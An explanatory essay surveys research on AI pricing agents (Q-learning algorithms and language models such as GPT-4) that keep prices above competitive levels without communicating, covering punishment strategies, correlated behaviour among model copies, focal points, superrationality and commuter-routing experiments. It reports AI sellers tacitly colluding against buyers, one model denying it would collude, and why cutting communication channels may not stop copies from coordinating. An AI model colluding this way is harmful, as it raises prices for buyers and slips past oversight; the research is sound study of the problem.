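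The calculation assumes that B notices the extra draw before the next round. If B takes *k* rounds to notice, A earns 20.25 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ 0.53. The seller with daily prices would still meet this condition if its rival took six years to notice. For patient sellers, whether the rival notices at all therefore matters much more than how quickly it does.

The threshold shows that restraint can last once it has started, but not that two systems which can't talk will ever start, because drawing 4 in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about repeated games in general. The theory describes which outcomes sellers can sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach, so researchers have had to build sellers and observe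 what they do.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The founding result comes from Calvano and colleagues, who examined both the prices that simulated pricing algorithms set and the strategies behind them. Earlier researchers had simulated such algorithms but mostly looked only at the prices.

Their sellers used *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with a row for every possible situation and a column for every possible action. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous round, and the action was the seller's next price. With 15 possible prices, the table had 225 rows (15 × 15) and 15 columns, for a total of 3,375 entries.

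After every round the algorithm updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets, and was 0.15 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. Suppose the entry for undercutting the rival is 100. The seller undercuts and earns 8, but the rival tends to respond with its own cut, which puts the seller in a row whose best entry is only 90. With δ at 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 90), or about 99. If this keeps happening, the entry for undercutting eventually drops below the entry for leaving the price alone.

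The algorithm mostly picks the price with the highest entry in its row, but sometimes it tries one at random. At first all its choices are random, and random choices become less frequent over time.

Calvano and colleagues put two such sellers in a simulated market. The sellers offered similar products that each cost 1 to make, and buyers could choose either or neither. The one-round equilibrium price is about 1.47. A single owner of both sellers would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. The algorithms started with no information about demand and no instruction to collude. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

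To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used the *profit gain*,

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit at the one-round equilibrium and πᴹ the profit under monopoly. Full competition gives 0 and perfect collusion gives 1. In the two-system example, if each system draws 3.5, it earns 17.5, and Δ = (17.5 − 16)/(18 − 16) = 75 per cent.

Calvano and colleagues found an average profit gain of 85 per cent in their main experiment, and between 70 and 90 per cent for every combination of learning rate and experimentation they tried. Prices were almost always above 1.47 but rarely as high as 1.92. Both sellers ended up charging the same price round after round in only a little over a quarter of the sessions. In the others, they settled on two different prices or moved through a short cycle.

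Making the sellers unequal didn't help buyers much. When one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's, the profit gain was still 71 per cent. A third seller that entered and left the market at random reduced the gain more, to below 60 per cent.

With middling settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is eight years if a round lasts five minutes. But they began to raise prices well before that, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first. To see how much of that training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, evidently because each algorithm had learned to deal with one particular rival, but it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

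### What happened after a forced price cut

Once a pair of sellers had settled on high prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single round and left the other free to respond. They chose the cut that would earn that seller the most in that round if its rival kept its price unchanged.

The rival cut its own price in the next round. If both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, roughly 13 per cent lower, whatever the size of the forced cut. The first seller could now set its own price again, but it also kept its price low, even though its rival's last price had been high. It had apparently learned to expect the rival's cut. Both prices then climbed back gradually, and in most cases the punishment was over after five to seven rounds.

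The cut reduced the first seller's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers charged even less in the next round before raising their prices again. If the prices had been drifting back to a resting level, they would have started to rise at once.

This punishment is much milder than a grim trigger, which Calvano and colleagues never saw in their experiments. They think this is because the algorithms sometimes try prices at random. Sooner or later one of them tries a low price, and under a grim trigger that would end the high prices for good. After a milder punishment, the pair can return to high prices.

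### Language models as sellers

Some economists doubted that Q-learning would matter outside the laboratory, because training is slow and costly and competitors can exploit the algorithm. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are already trained when a company starts using them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested them in the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024).

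Both sellers ran on GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller. They played 300 rounds. In each round, a seller received the prices both had charged over the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula, and nothing in its instructions suggested that its rival was a computer. The provider did not train its models on these exchanges, so one seller's experience could not reach the other through training.

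Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, or sets of written instructions for a model. Both set the goal of the highest long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first also had an instruction that the seller should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

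Over the last 50 rounds, sellers with the second prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the equilibrium price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Sellers with the first prompt charged considerably more, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. The second prompt included the fact that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Sellers with the first prompt already had this information, since they answered yes every time they were asked whether it was true.

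A merchant could easily write either prompt without thinking about collusion, and would learn little by asking the model whether it would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The profit gain, calculated from average profits, was about 43 per cent, well below GPT-4's near-monopoly result but far above the competitive level.

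Fish and colleagues also tried auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a single round, two bidders who both value an item at *v* should bid *v*, which leaves them no profit. After each auction, a bidder learned what bid would have been enough to win. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of *v* when their prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

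Later experiments changed the model, the market or the instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download. Two sellers that could see each other's past prices and were told to maximise profit over a long horizon ended up charging about 22 per cent more than the equilibrium price. In the market used by Fish and colleagues, where the monopoly price is 31 per cent above equilibrium, GPT-5.2's average price was also 22 per cent above equilibrium.

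Bichler and colleagues chose a harsher market, where the two products are identical and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. The equilibrium price there is close to the cost of production. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices, and set a new price every round, still kept prices well above cost. (They behaved differently when they couldn't see the rival's prices, which is a matter for the next section.)

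In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price one step after a round with sales and lowered it one step after a round without any. From the third round on, the model charged the same price as the rule. Because equal prices split the buyers, the rule made sales every round and kept raising its price, and the model's price rose with it. By round 21, both had reached the highest price the experiment allowed. The rule had no representation of a rival, so one seller that responds to prices in the right way can be enough to push both prices up. However, this was a single run against an unusually predictable opponent.

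*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes two language models that acted as sellers in several markets. Each saw the other's prices but not its costs, sales or profits. A separate model read the trading records and rewrote the general advice given to both sellers. After three rounds, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level, including in markets that were new to the sellers. Total profit did not change significantly.

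Tian forbade the second model to turn the advice into a secret channel. Even so, these sellers were less isolated than those in Fish and colleagues' study, because both worked from the same advice, and its author had read both sides' records. Some of the steadiness may come from that shared advice rather than from anything the sellers read in each other's prices.

### More than two sellers

Adding sellers should make restraint harder, because each has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose. If three systems draw on the resource in the example, each earns 12 under restraint, 16 by deviating and 9 at the one-round equilibrium, so δ must be at least (16 − 12)/(16 − 9) = 0.57. The table extends the calculation to five systems and includes results from two experiments. The experiments used markets that differ from the example and from each other, so only the trend within each column is informative.

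| Sellers | Lowest δ for restraint in the example | Profit gain, Calvano and colleagues | Price above equilibrium, Keppo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.64 | not tested | 3% |

The threshold rises only slowly, and a seller that sets prices daily would meet it in every row. The experiments show a steeper decline, which suggests that finding a common price and sticking to it is a bigger obstacle than the temptation to cheat. Keppo and colleagues saw this directly. Their sellers took longer to settle with each seller added, and a group of five never settled within the experiment.

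The surprising jump to 36 per cent with three sellers needn't mean that three collude better than two, because a third seller leaves more room for prices to rise above equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium price falls from 4 to 3 when a third seller joins, while the price that maximises joint profit stays at 6. That price is 100 per cent above equilibrium with three sellers, compared with 50 per cent with two.

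AI systems can sometimes coordinate even in a market with five firms. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets (2026)* had five firms, all run by GPT-4, choose how much to produce and how much to invest. In three experiments, the average price was between 12 and 32 per cent above equilibrium. The leading firms accounted for most of the reduction in output, but every firm earned at least its equilibrium profit.

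### Petrol stations in Germany

The sellers described so far all traded in simulated markets. There is little public data on language models setting prices in real markets, because they haven't been doing it for long. Older pricing software has been in use longer, and petrol stations are a good place to study its effects because they sell almost the same product, compete with a few neighbours and display their prices on large signs.

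Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Keppo and colleagues report that the study found pricing software increased margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. For a station with a single rival, this means margins rose only if both stations used the software.

The comparison rules out some simple explanations. If the software had just been better at judging demand, or had learned badly and charged too much, a station's margins should have risen even when its rival still set prices by hand. Margins rose only when both stations adopted the software, which is what coordination would produce. But two similar programs might also have raised prices together for another reason, such as responding in the same way to changes in wholesale prices.

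Another difficulty is that firms typically don't disclose whether they use the software, as Calvano and colleagues note, so researchers have to infer adoption from prices. A station that suddenly starts changing its price more often, or following its neighbour faster, has probably installed the software. This method will misclassify some stations. Random errors mix users with non-users, which makes the software's effect look smaller than it is. Systematic errors do more harm. For example, the method might pick out stations that came under new management, and the new managers might have raised prices anyway.

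### Coordination or poor learning?

High prices don't prove that sellers are coordinating. Two sellers will both overcharge, without responding to each other, if neither has discovered that cutting its price would raise its profit. A firm would probably soon replace software that misses such easy profits, and better learning would bring prices down. But if the sellers are coordinating, better learning could instead keep prices high.

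The computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak ran into this problem in 2008. Their Q-learning firms raised prices by producing less than the equilibrium amount, which they called collusion. But as Calvano and colleagues point out, output fell even further when the firms had no memory of past rounds and no interest in future ones. Such firms can't punish a rival for what it did earlier and have no reason to fear punishment themselves, so their low output looks like a failure to learn.

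Calvano and colleagues ran similar controls and got the opposite result. Without memory, their sellers made little more than the competitive profit. When sellers had memory but gave future profits less weight, the profit gain fell steadily, from over 80 per cent at a discount factor of 0.95 to 16 per cent at 0.35. A grim trigger would stop working in their market at about 0.40, so the high prices had largely disappeared by the point where they should in theory. Up to 12 percentage points of the remaining gain could come from the list of permitted prices, which didn't include the exact equilibrium price. The gain rose slightly again at still lower discount factors, which doesn't fit this pattern. Calvano and colleagues think this is because the discount factor also affects how fast the algorithm learns.

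They also calculated whether each seller could have done better against its rival's final strategy. In about half the sessions of the main experiment neither could, and on average the sellers missed out on only 0.2 per cent of their profit. Their strategies were less accurate in situations they rarely reached. Still, these checks and the forced price cut are strong evidence that the Q-learning sellers were coordinating.

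Other algorithms do seem to keep prices high by mistake. Bichler and colleagues let seven standard learning algorithms play one another, and themselves, for ten million rounds in their market with identical products. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices. In the clearest exception, two sellers using a method called UCB stayed near the highest permitted price. UCB records what each of its own prices has earned and doesn't use the rival's prices, so it is hard to see how it could be punishing a rival for a particular price cut.

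Fish and colleagues report that *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) found that speculators using Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. Slow learning is less of an obstacle in trading than in shops because, as Calvano and colleagues observe, millions of interactions can take place in days or even hours. They add that traders usually have less power over prices than shops do, but that even a small effect on prices could bring large profits.

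The profits alone fit both explanations. Speculators might trade cautiously because they expect the others to respond to a large order, or because they all learned to be too timid from a few early losses. Forcing one trader to change its orders can distinguish the two. The other traders will respond in a way that makes the change unprofitable if they are coordinating, but not if they have only learned badly.

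For language models, the evidence is more mixed. They can find good prices. When GPT-4 had the market to itself, it earned at least 99 per cent of the maximum profit in 96 per cent of the last 200 rounds. Keppo and colleagues checked that their sellers could find both the monopoly price and the one-round equilibrium to within 5 per cent. The strongest evidence is that when they told two sellers to consider only immediate profit, prices fell to the competitive level, as they should if the threat of later punishment had been keeping them high. But the instruction may have simply prompted the models to charge the price that economics textbooks give for a short-sighted seller, since, as Keppo and colleagues mention, the models were trained on such textbooks.

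Fish and colleagues looked for fear of punishment in the sellers' notes. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced a seller's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the seller set its price again. It charged 0.039 more on average, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. The notes therefore influence the price, although the experiment also deleted whatever else the seller had written. It is less clear how often worry about a price war affected prices, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned one.

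The sellers responded only weakly to each other's prices. With the first prompt, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was on average about 1 cent lower in the next round. With the second prompt, it was about a fifth of a cent lower. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with reward and punishment, and the response was stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices. But it looks too small to deter a rival that calculated whether undercutting was profitable. The Q-learning sellers had responded to a forced price cut by lowering a price of 1.78 by more than 20 cents. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Fish and colleagues measured responses to ordinary price changes, and a language model might respond more sharply to a sudden large cut.

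Some GPT-4 sellers with the first prompt charged more than the monopoly price. Even coordinating sellers would both earn more at a lower price, so at least part of the overcharging was a mistake.

Fish and colleagues added to the second prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. This result seems to count against coordination but probably doesn't, because the instruction doesn't give a discount factor. A seller with a discount factor of 0.99, far above the threshold for restraint, would still satisfy the instruction completely.

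*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* offers a different argument for coordination. The five firms invested close to the equilibrium amount, which suggests that they could solve the problem and chose to produce less. But a firm could invest the right amount and still misjudge how much to produce. In the two-system example, if A draws 3 while B stays at 4, A earns 15 instead of 16 and B earns 20. A leading firm that held back like this, with no response from the others, would be making a mistake that benefits its rivals. To show coordination, one would have to change a leading firm's output and see whether the other firms respond.

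Keppo and colleagues argue that their sellers' high prices leave buyers worse off whatever the mechanism, which they don't claim to know. That is a good reason to measure prices first, but lowering them still requires knowing the cause. Shortening a seller's horizon stops the threat of punishment from keeping its price high, but it won't help if the seller has simply failed to find a better price.

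## Acting alike because the systems are alike

The language models in the pricing experiments could read each other's past prices, but there were none in the first round. Their opening prices therefore show what such systems do when they have no messages and nothing to observe. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets with four sellers, using a cheap model from each of four companies. All 220 sellers that ran on Google's Gemini opened at 3.00, and all 220 that ran on Anthropic's Claude opened at 2.50. Language models choose their words partly at random, so copies of the same model could have chosen different prices. Opening prices did vary widely among sellers that ran on OpenAI's GPT, with an average of 1.87.

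The Gemini sellers acted alike because they had a common origin, so this is correlated behaviour. Acting alike didn't always benefit them. In four of the 20 markets where every seller ran on Gemini, the price stayed at 3.00, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned at the one-round equilibrium.

Isolated systems can also match on purpose because they expect to be alike, and from the outside the two cases look the same.

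### Focal points

People who can't communicate often make matching choices by picking a focal point, an idea Thomas Schelling introduced in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1 time in 100, but people often name 1, 50 or 100. The rules don't favour these numbers, so each player has to consider which ones the other would notice.

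Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the idea in a 1994 paper by asking some participants to give an answer and others to give the same answer as an unseen partner. Two people asked to name a flower may both say "rose" just because it comes to mind first, so their matching answers are evidence of coordination only if people match more often when they try to. In these experiments, the participants who were trying to match did so more often.

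*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for more than 20 models, using questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Depending on the instruction, the model either simply chose an option or earned points only if it chose the same one as its partner, which the instruction described as another language model.

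To measure matching, Aharon and colleagues calculated the probability that two answers drawn at random from the sample are the same. If *n* is the number of answers and *m*ⱼ is the number that went to option *j*, this probability is

Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

They then multiplied this probability by the number of options, so that random choice gives an index of about 1. For example, if six of ten people choose Saturday night and the other four options get one vote each, the probability is 30/90, or one third. Multiplying by the five options gives an index of 1.67.

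The table gives the average index across 14 questions from each city. Meta makes the Llama models, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Each model row combines two or three versions.

| | Simply choosing | Trying to match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.85 | 0.73 |
| Amsterdam: Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Amsterdam: Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.15 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 2.18 | 0.98 |
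| Nottingham: Llama | 2.21 | 2.50 | 0.29 |
| Nottingham: Qwen | 1.99 | 2.14 | 0.15 |

People barely beat chance when they chose without trying to match, and matched far more often when they tried. The models matched almost as often without trying. On a question with five options, an index of 2.21 means that two answers match 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Most of the matching in this table is correlated behaviour, which would have happened even if no model had made any prediction about a partner, although Aharon and colleagues conclude that models have a remarkable ability to coordinate without communication.

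On one question, the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People who tried to match overwhelmingly chose money, which raised their index from 1.46 to 4.33. Trying to match slightly lowered the index for a pool of seven models, from 2.80 to 2.71.

Different answers may stand out to models and to people. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly named 2000, while models often named 1979 because it is the only prime. When Aharon and colleagues combined answers from people and from one of OpenAI's models, the Nottingham index was 0.87 lower than for people alone. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

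The models also tended to take the first option on the list, often explaining that another model would probably do the same. This works for two copies that see the same list, but Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options. Letting a model reason for longer didn't help, because it often still took the first option after writing more elaborate arguments. An operator who wants to prevent matches could shuffle the options separately for each system, which removes part of the common cause without changing any communication channel. Shared instructions make matches more likely. When Aharon and colleagues told the Qwen models that they and their partners were from Amsterdam, the index rose from 1.92 to 2.80.

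### Trials that move together

Sellers can end up with high prices even if their software ignores rivals. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied such algorithms in a 2021 paper in *Marketing Science*. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), the three found that if profits contain little enough random noise, the algorithms eventually start trying prices in step with each other, and prices end up above the competitive level.

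The two sellers from the earlier example show how this can happen. Suppose each tries selling either 3 or 4 units a round. A's profit depends on both choices:

| | B sells 3 | B sells 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A sells 3 | 18 | 15 |
| A sells 4 | 20 | 16 |

A doesn't know that B exists. It records what it earns from selling each amount and gradually settles on the amount with the higher average earnings. If B's trials are unrelated to A's and B sells 3 half the time, A earns an average of 16.5 from selling 3 and 18 from selling 4. A therefore settles on 4, and B does too for the same reason.

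Now suppose both always try the same amount at the same time. A averages 18 when it sells 3 and 16 when it sells 4, so it settles on 3. A's records are accurate but misleading, because they contain no round in which A sold 4 while B sold 3.

The trials needn't match perfectly. If B tries the same amount as A in a share *m* of rounds, A's average profit is

- from selling 3: 18*m* + 15(1 − *m*) = 15 + 3*m*
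- from selling 4: 16*m* + 20(1 − *m*) = 20 − 4*m*.

Selling 3 looks better if 15 + 3*m* > 20 − 4*m*, which means *m* > 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Whether the sellers keep trying the same options at the same time depends on noise. UCB, the method behind the high prices that Bichler and colleagues found in one pairing, picks the option with the highest sum of average profit so far and a bonus that is larger for options the seller has rarely tried. The rule involves no chance, so two copies with the same records make the same choice, earn the same profit and still have the same records in the next round. But if A gets a rush of customers one day and B doesn't, their records differ, and sooner or later A sells 4 while B sells 3. A then discovers the profit of 20. With a lot of noise this happens often and the sellers compete, but with very little it may hardly happen.

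This is correlated behaviour, though the sellers are not completely isolated. B's choices affect A's profits, which affect what A tries next, so the pair fails the test of noninterference. But A would respond in the same way if a change in the weather affected its profits. Forcing A to sell 4 while B sells 3 would also distinguish this pair from the Q-learning sellers, whose rivals punished a forced price cut. A would earn 20 and might well sell 4 again.

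Some proposed remedies would not affect sellers whose algorithms ignore competitors' prices. For example, *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay recommend prohibiting pricing algorithms that base their prices on competitors' prices. Making each algorithm try prices at its own random times would do more to keep the algorithms from running their trials at the same time.

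### Playing against a copy

The table of profits above is also a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever B does, A earns more by choosing 4, yet both earn more if both choose 3 than if both choose 4. Suppose they play a single round, so neither can punish the other later. Suppose also that B is an exact copy of A with the same instructions, and that A knows this, but there is no link between them.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that each should choose 3. Identical reasoners facing an identical problem will reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are 18 each and 16 each, and 18 is better. He called this *superrationality*. It requires only that each player be confident the other will reason the same way, without any promise or goodwill between them.

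Causal decision theorists, such as the philosopher David Lewis, reject the argument. They hold that a choice should be judged by what it causes. A's choice doesn't cause B's, so they think A should treat B's choice as already settled, even if A doesn't know what it is. Let *q* be the probability that B chooses 3. A then expects 15 + 3*q* from choosing 3 and 16 + 4*q* from choosing 4. Choosing 4 is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* is. If A chooses 3, it gets good evidence that B has chosen 3 too, but it hasn't caused B's choice and has given up some profit.

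Hofstadter's calculation differs because it lets the probability of B's choice depend on A's. If A thinks B will match it with probability *m*, A expects 15 + 3*m* from choosing 3 and 20 − 4*m* from choosing 4, so 3 is better when *m* is above about 71 per cent. The formulas and threshold are the same for the sellers whose trials move together. A seller that averages its past profits can therefore settle on the same choice as someone following Hofstadter's argument, without knowing that it has a rival.

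An exact copy with the same inputs can't choose differently unless chance enters into the choice, so a causal reasoner who hopes for 20 can't get it. But causal reasoners are right that A can't change what made the copies alike, because it happened before they chose. A developer who writes one program for both copies does cause both choices, so even a causal decision theorist would tell one who wants the highest total profit to write a program that chooses 3. Two AI systems might therefore hold back because their training made them do so, whether or not they would accept Hofstadter's argument.

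If A chooses 3 because it expects its copy to do the same, the two are coordinating, and cutting a channel between them can't prevent it. An operator could instead keep A from finding out that B is a copy, or give the two different information, so that A has less reason to expect B to make the same choice.

Current models can do some of what this reasoning requires. In the matching games, they explained their choices by what another language model would do. But those games never rewarded a model for choosing differently from its partner, so they don't show whether a model would give up profit because of such a prediction. Pricing experiments offer a rough check, because sellers that reason this way should collude more with copies of themselves than with different models. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that compared pairs of sellers running on the same model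 with pairs running on models from different companies. The same-model pairs did not collude more strongly. This is only weak evidence against twin reasoning, since a seller would first have to know that its rival was a copy.

### Fifty copies on two roads

Sometimes copies need to choose differently from one another, and then their similarity is a handicap. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commute repeatedly on two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* commuters take a road, the trip takes

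20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes.

An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent knew which road it had taken on the last five days and how long each trip took, but exchanged no messages with the others.

With no further information, nearly every agent changed roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. Like the sellers in a market with little noise, they came to act alike just by responding in the same way to their own results.

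Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents a daily message. Reporting the previous day's travel times on both roads brought the average down to 71 minutes, and naming the road that had been less crowded brought it down to 64. In other runs, they added a sentence to this tip, warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, which might congest the recommended road. The average rose to 95 minutes.

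About 96 per cent of the agents took the same road day after day. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Such a split is not a Nash equilibrium, yet the agents were still crowding onto one road after 100 rounds in all ten runs. In a sample of the agents' stated reasons, 89 per cent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons may not be what determined the agents' choices, but they fit the behaviour. Each agent stayed put because it expected the others to switch.

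The agents based their choices on what they expected of each other, but those choices didn't fit together, so they failed to coordinate. Superrational drivers would have avoided this by tossing a coin. Each would know that the other 49 reason exactly as it does, and would therefore see that no single road is right for all of them. If all 50 tossed a coin, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes. The agents evidently predicted what the other drivers would do without considering that those drivers might be making the same prediction.

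People did much better than agents. In twelve groups of 20 people, the average trip took about 62 minutes, whether participants received the travel times or the tip with the warning. Groups of 20 agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, whereas 98 of 100 agents that received the warning almost always avoided it. The variety among people probably helped balance traffic between the roads, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

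Ezaki and colleagues also made the copies less alike by giving them different information. In groups of 20, they sent the warning to some agents and the travel times to the rest. The average trip took 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, 65 when five agents did and 95 when all 20 did. Agents that received the travel times leaned towards the less crowded road, and agents that received the warning leaned strongly away from it, so a mixed group came closer to an even split.

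When agents and people shared the roads under the warning, people gradually learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, trips averaged 44 minutes for people and 80 minutes for agents. If these had been real commuters, those who relied on an assistant would have spent almost twice as long on the road as those who chose for themselves.

Different companies' models can make the same mistake. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to avoid the recommended road, but it added only about 3 minutes to the average trip for Haiku and 5 for Gemini, and neither model got stuck on one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered reduced its average trip with the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck on one road even without the warning when it used its default reasoning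 setting, and its average trip was 92 minutes.

In every prompt, Ezaki and colleagues asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing. They also didn't put different companies' models on the same roads, so it is unclear how much mixing them would have helped.

### When mixing models lowers prices

Using different models should weaken each of these mechanisms, because they all depend on systems being alike. This may help less in a market with visible prices, where a seller can follow a rival's prices even if the two run on different models. Lee tested this by comparing markets where all four sellers ran on the same model with markets that mixed models.

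With a single model, the result depended heavily on which model was used. The profit gain, which is 0 at the one-round equilibrium and 100 per cent under monopoly, averaged 79 per cent for Claude, 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT sellers had a gain of −15 per cent, mostly because their prices drifted so high that buyers left.

The gain averaged 31 per cent across all the mixed markets and 40 per cent across the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92 per cent, more than either model reached in a single-model market. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 73 per cent, but two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached 33 per cent. The market with one seller of each kind had a gain of only 2 per cent and an average price of 1.41, not far above the equilibrium price of 1.33.

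Lee attributes this pattern largely to the opening prices. Gemini sellers started at 3.00, cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped, and their rivals tended to settle near the same level. One Gemini seller among four was not enough to hold the price up. The evidence for individual two-model combinations is weak, since none of the differences was clearly significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. The result for the four-model market is firmer and was nearly the same in two separate batches of runs.

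These high prices may not all have come from coordination. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. In markets with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged about six cents more than their rivals and earned less. They may have accepted lower earnings to avoid a price war, or they may have stopped adjusting their prices. If sellers share a habit of leaving prices alone, prices could stay high without any threat of punishment.

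Keppo and colleagues changed one thing at a time in markets with two sellers. They made one seller short-sighted by telling it to count only immediate profit, or hid its rival's past prices from it. They also paired a language model with a Q-learning algorithm, and a larger version of a model with a smaller one. The table gives the average price relative to the one-round equilibrium. For pairs that never settled, it uses the lower of the two final prices.

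| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see past prices | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Language model and trained Q-learning algorithm | +2% | not tested |
| Same, but the algorithm keeps learning | +8% | not tested |
| Larger and smaller version | +21% | not tested |

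The first two changes weaken the threat of punishment, because a short-sighted seller doesn't fear it and a seller that can't see its rival's prices may not notice being undercut. In the earlier example, restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.53 if the rival always notices. Under the formula that Keppo and colleagues derive, the minimum rises to 0.69 if the rival notices half the time and 0.92 if it notices one time in ten. In one run, the seller with full information worked out that its rival would stay at 1.60, then undercut it by charging 1.55.

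With GPT-5-mini, both changes lowered the price, but it remained above the monopoly price, which is 31 per cent above equilibrium. Part of this overcharge must be a mistake, as with the GPT-4 sellers that charged more than a monopolist would. Keppo and colleagues also ran each of these conditions only five times. Still, a difference that removes most of the overcharge with one model may leave prices above the monopoly level with another.

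A language model and a Q-learning algorithm never settled on a common price in any 1,000-round run. The language model tried to hold its price steady, but the algorithm kept changing its own and often undercut it. Each can keep prices high with another seller of its own kind, but neither had learned to do so with the other.

A larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 settled on nearly the same price as two copies of the larger one, although they took 458 rounds instead of 195. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the larger version led and the smaller one followed. Both versions had also learned to reason from the same DeepSeek model, so a company that buys two sizes of one model may get products that share much of their training.

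## What cutting communication achieves and what it costs

In most of the pricing experiments, sellers saw what their rivals had charged in earlier rounds, but many real sellers never see their rivals' prices. A steelmaker that negotiates its contracts in private sees only its own orders, so after a bad month it can't tell whether demand was weak or a rival gave secret discounts. Cutting communication should hinder collusion most in a market like this, and *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) proves a version of that claim.

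### Sellers who can't see each other

A threat of punishment deters seller A from a breach only if its rival, B, is likely to notice. Let η be the most that A's choice can change the probability of anything B might observe in one round. η is 1 if B sees A's choice exactly and 0 if nothing B sees depends on it.

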